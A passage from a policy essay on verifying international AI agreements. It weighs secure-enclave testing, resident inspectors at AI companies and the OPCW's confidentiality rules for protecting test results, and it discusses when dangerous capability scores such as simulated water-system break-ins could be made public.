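In the invented case, each government could write its own 40 simulated systems and receive a score between 0 and 40, which carries less than six bits of information. All 60 governments' scores together would total about 40 bytes, far too little to reveal a transcript or the model's weights. The scores would also be better evidence than the company's report, because the company could not have prepared its model for questions it had never seen.

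The method still requires trust, because it fails if the chip maker colludes with the company that runs the computers, or if the secret keys inside the chips leak. In the trial, Google owned both the model and the cloud service, so the evaluators depended heavily on the chip makers. China might not accept that arrangement for a test on American chips.

The size of the computation is another limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes current enclaves as better suited to limited checks on a single chip than to verifying the training of a leading model. A test of break-ins is also more complicated than a list of questions, because the simulated water systems would have to run inside the enclave and a program would have to check whether each attack had succeeded. If a government doubted the program's result, somebody would still have to read the transcript.

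Until the hardware improves, people can do more of the checking at the company. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes the general point that physical inspections can often replace technical methods that are not ready. Scher's precedent for resident auditors is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A resident inspector could watch a government's test run on the company's own computers and report the score. This would keep the file in one place, but the inspector would learn a great deal about the company and eventually take that knowledge to another job.

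### The case for adopting the OPCW's rules

Companies and governments are unlikely to accept inspections unless they trust that their secrets will be protected. The chemical industry supported the Convention only on the condition that its confidential information would be protected. In the 1990s, the US drug industry lobbied against a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons because it feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). AI developers may have even more to lose. Negotiators could offer them rules that 193 governments already accept.

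Copying those rules would also save time. The IAEA did not have its standard inspection agreement until 13 years after its founding, according to the same paper. AI negotiators probably could not wait that long, and they could reuse much of the OPCW's text with little change. Collecting only the minimum data needed, numbering copies, logging access and putting job descriptions in writing would help protect an AI company's test results.

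Critics can object that the Annex's familiar text may reassure people more than it should. Chemical companies accepted its rules for process diagrams, whose loss rarely endangers the public. An AI company's lawyers would also notice that the treaty body could leak a secret and owe nothing. Supporters can reasonably reply that negotiators could copy the handling rules and write new remedies, but governments are less likely to agree on remedies than on any other part.

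The OPCW's experience is some evidence that inspectors can visit thousands of commercial sites without causing the wave of industrial espionage that some people feared. The OPCW reported only two serious breaches in three years. One objection is that this record proves little, because leaks can go unnoticed and the lack of known disputes has several possible explanations. But no alternative has a better record in AI, because no treaty body has held this kind of data.

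### The case against

The OPCW's system is based on the assumption that an organisation will hold secrets, that some will leak, and that it can then limit the damage and punish someone. This approach is poorly suited to model weights or working attacks, because one leak could do most of the harm within days. On this view, a treaty body should hold nothing dangerous, and negotiators should work on enclaves and on-site tests instead of better rules for handling files.

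This argument is right about the weights, but a treaty body would still need a confidentiality system. Even if it never removed a file, it would have inspection reports, travel plans, scores and staff who remembered what they had seen. Somebody would have to decide who could read the scores and what to do if an inspector disclosed confidential information. The less information the treaty body held, the better the OPCW's ordinary rules would work for what it did hold.

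Membership is a harder problem, because the Convention's members share their declarations with one another. In AI, a few rival powers have both the strongest reason to check on each other and the greatest ability to use what they learn. If the treaty entitles them to the details, classification will not keep the details from them, but without the details they may not believe the results. Enclaves could eventually reduce this conflict by letting rivals run their own tests, but for now negotiators would have to choose how much each side must reveal.

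Secrecy could also keep the public from learning about a danger. Under the OPCW's rules, the treaty body would need the government's consent, or a decision by the member states, to publish that a model had broken into 31 of 40 water systems. People who live near such systems have a strong interest in knowing this, and the Douma dispute showed how little outsiders trust conclusions whose evidence they cannot see. An early announcement could invite attacks, which justifies a delay while water companies make repairs, but not keeping the score secret indefinitely. The treaty could require the body to publish the capability and the score within six months of a listing, and to keep the transcripts locked up at the company.
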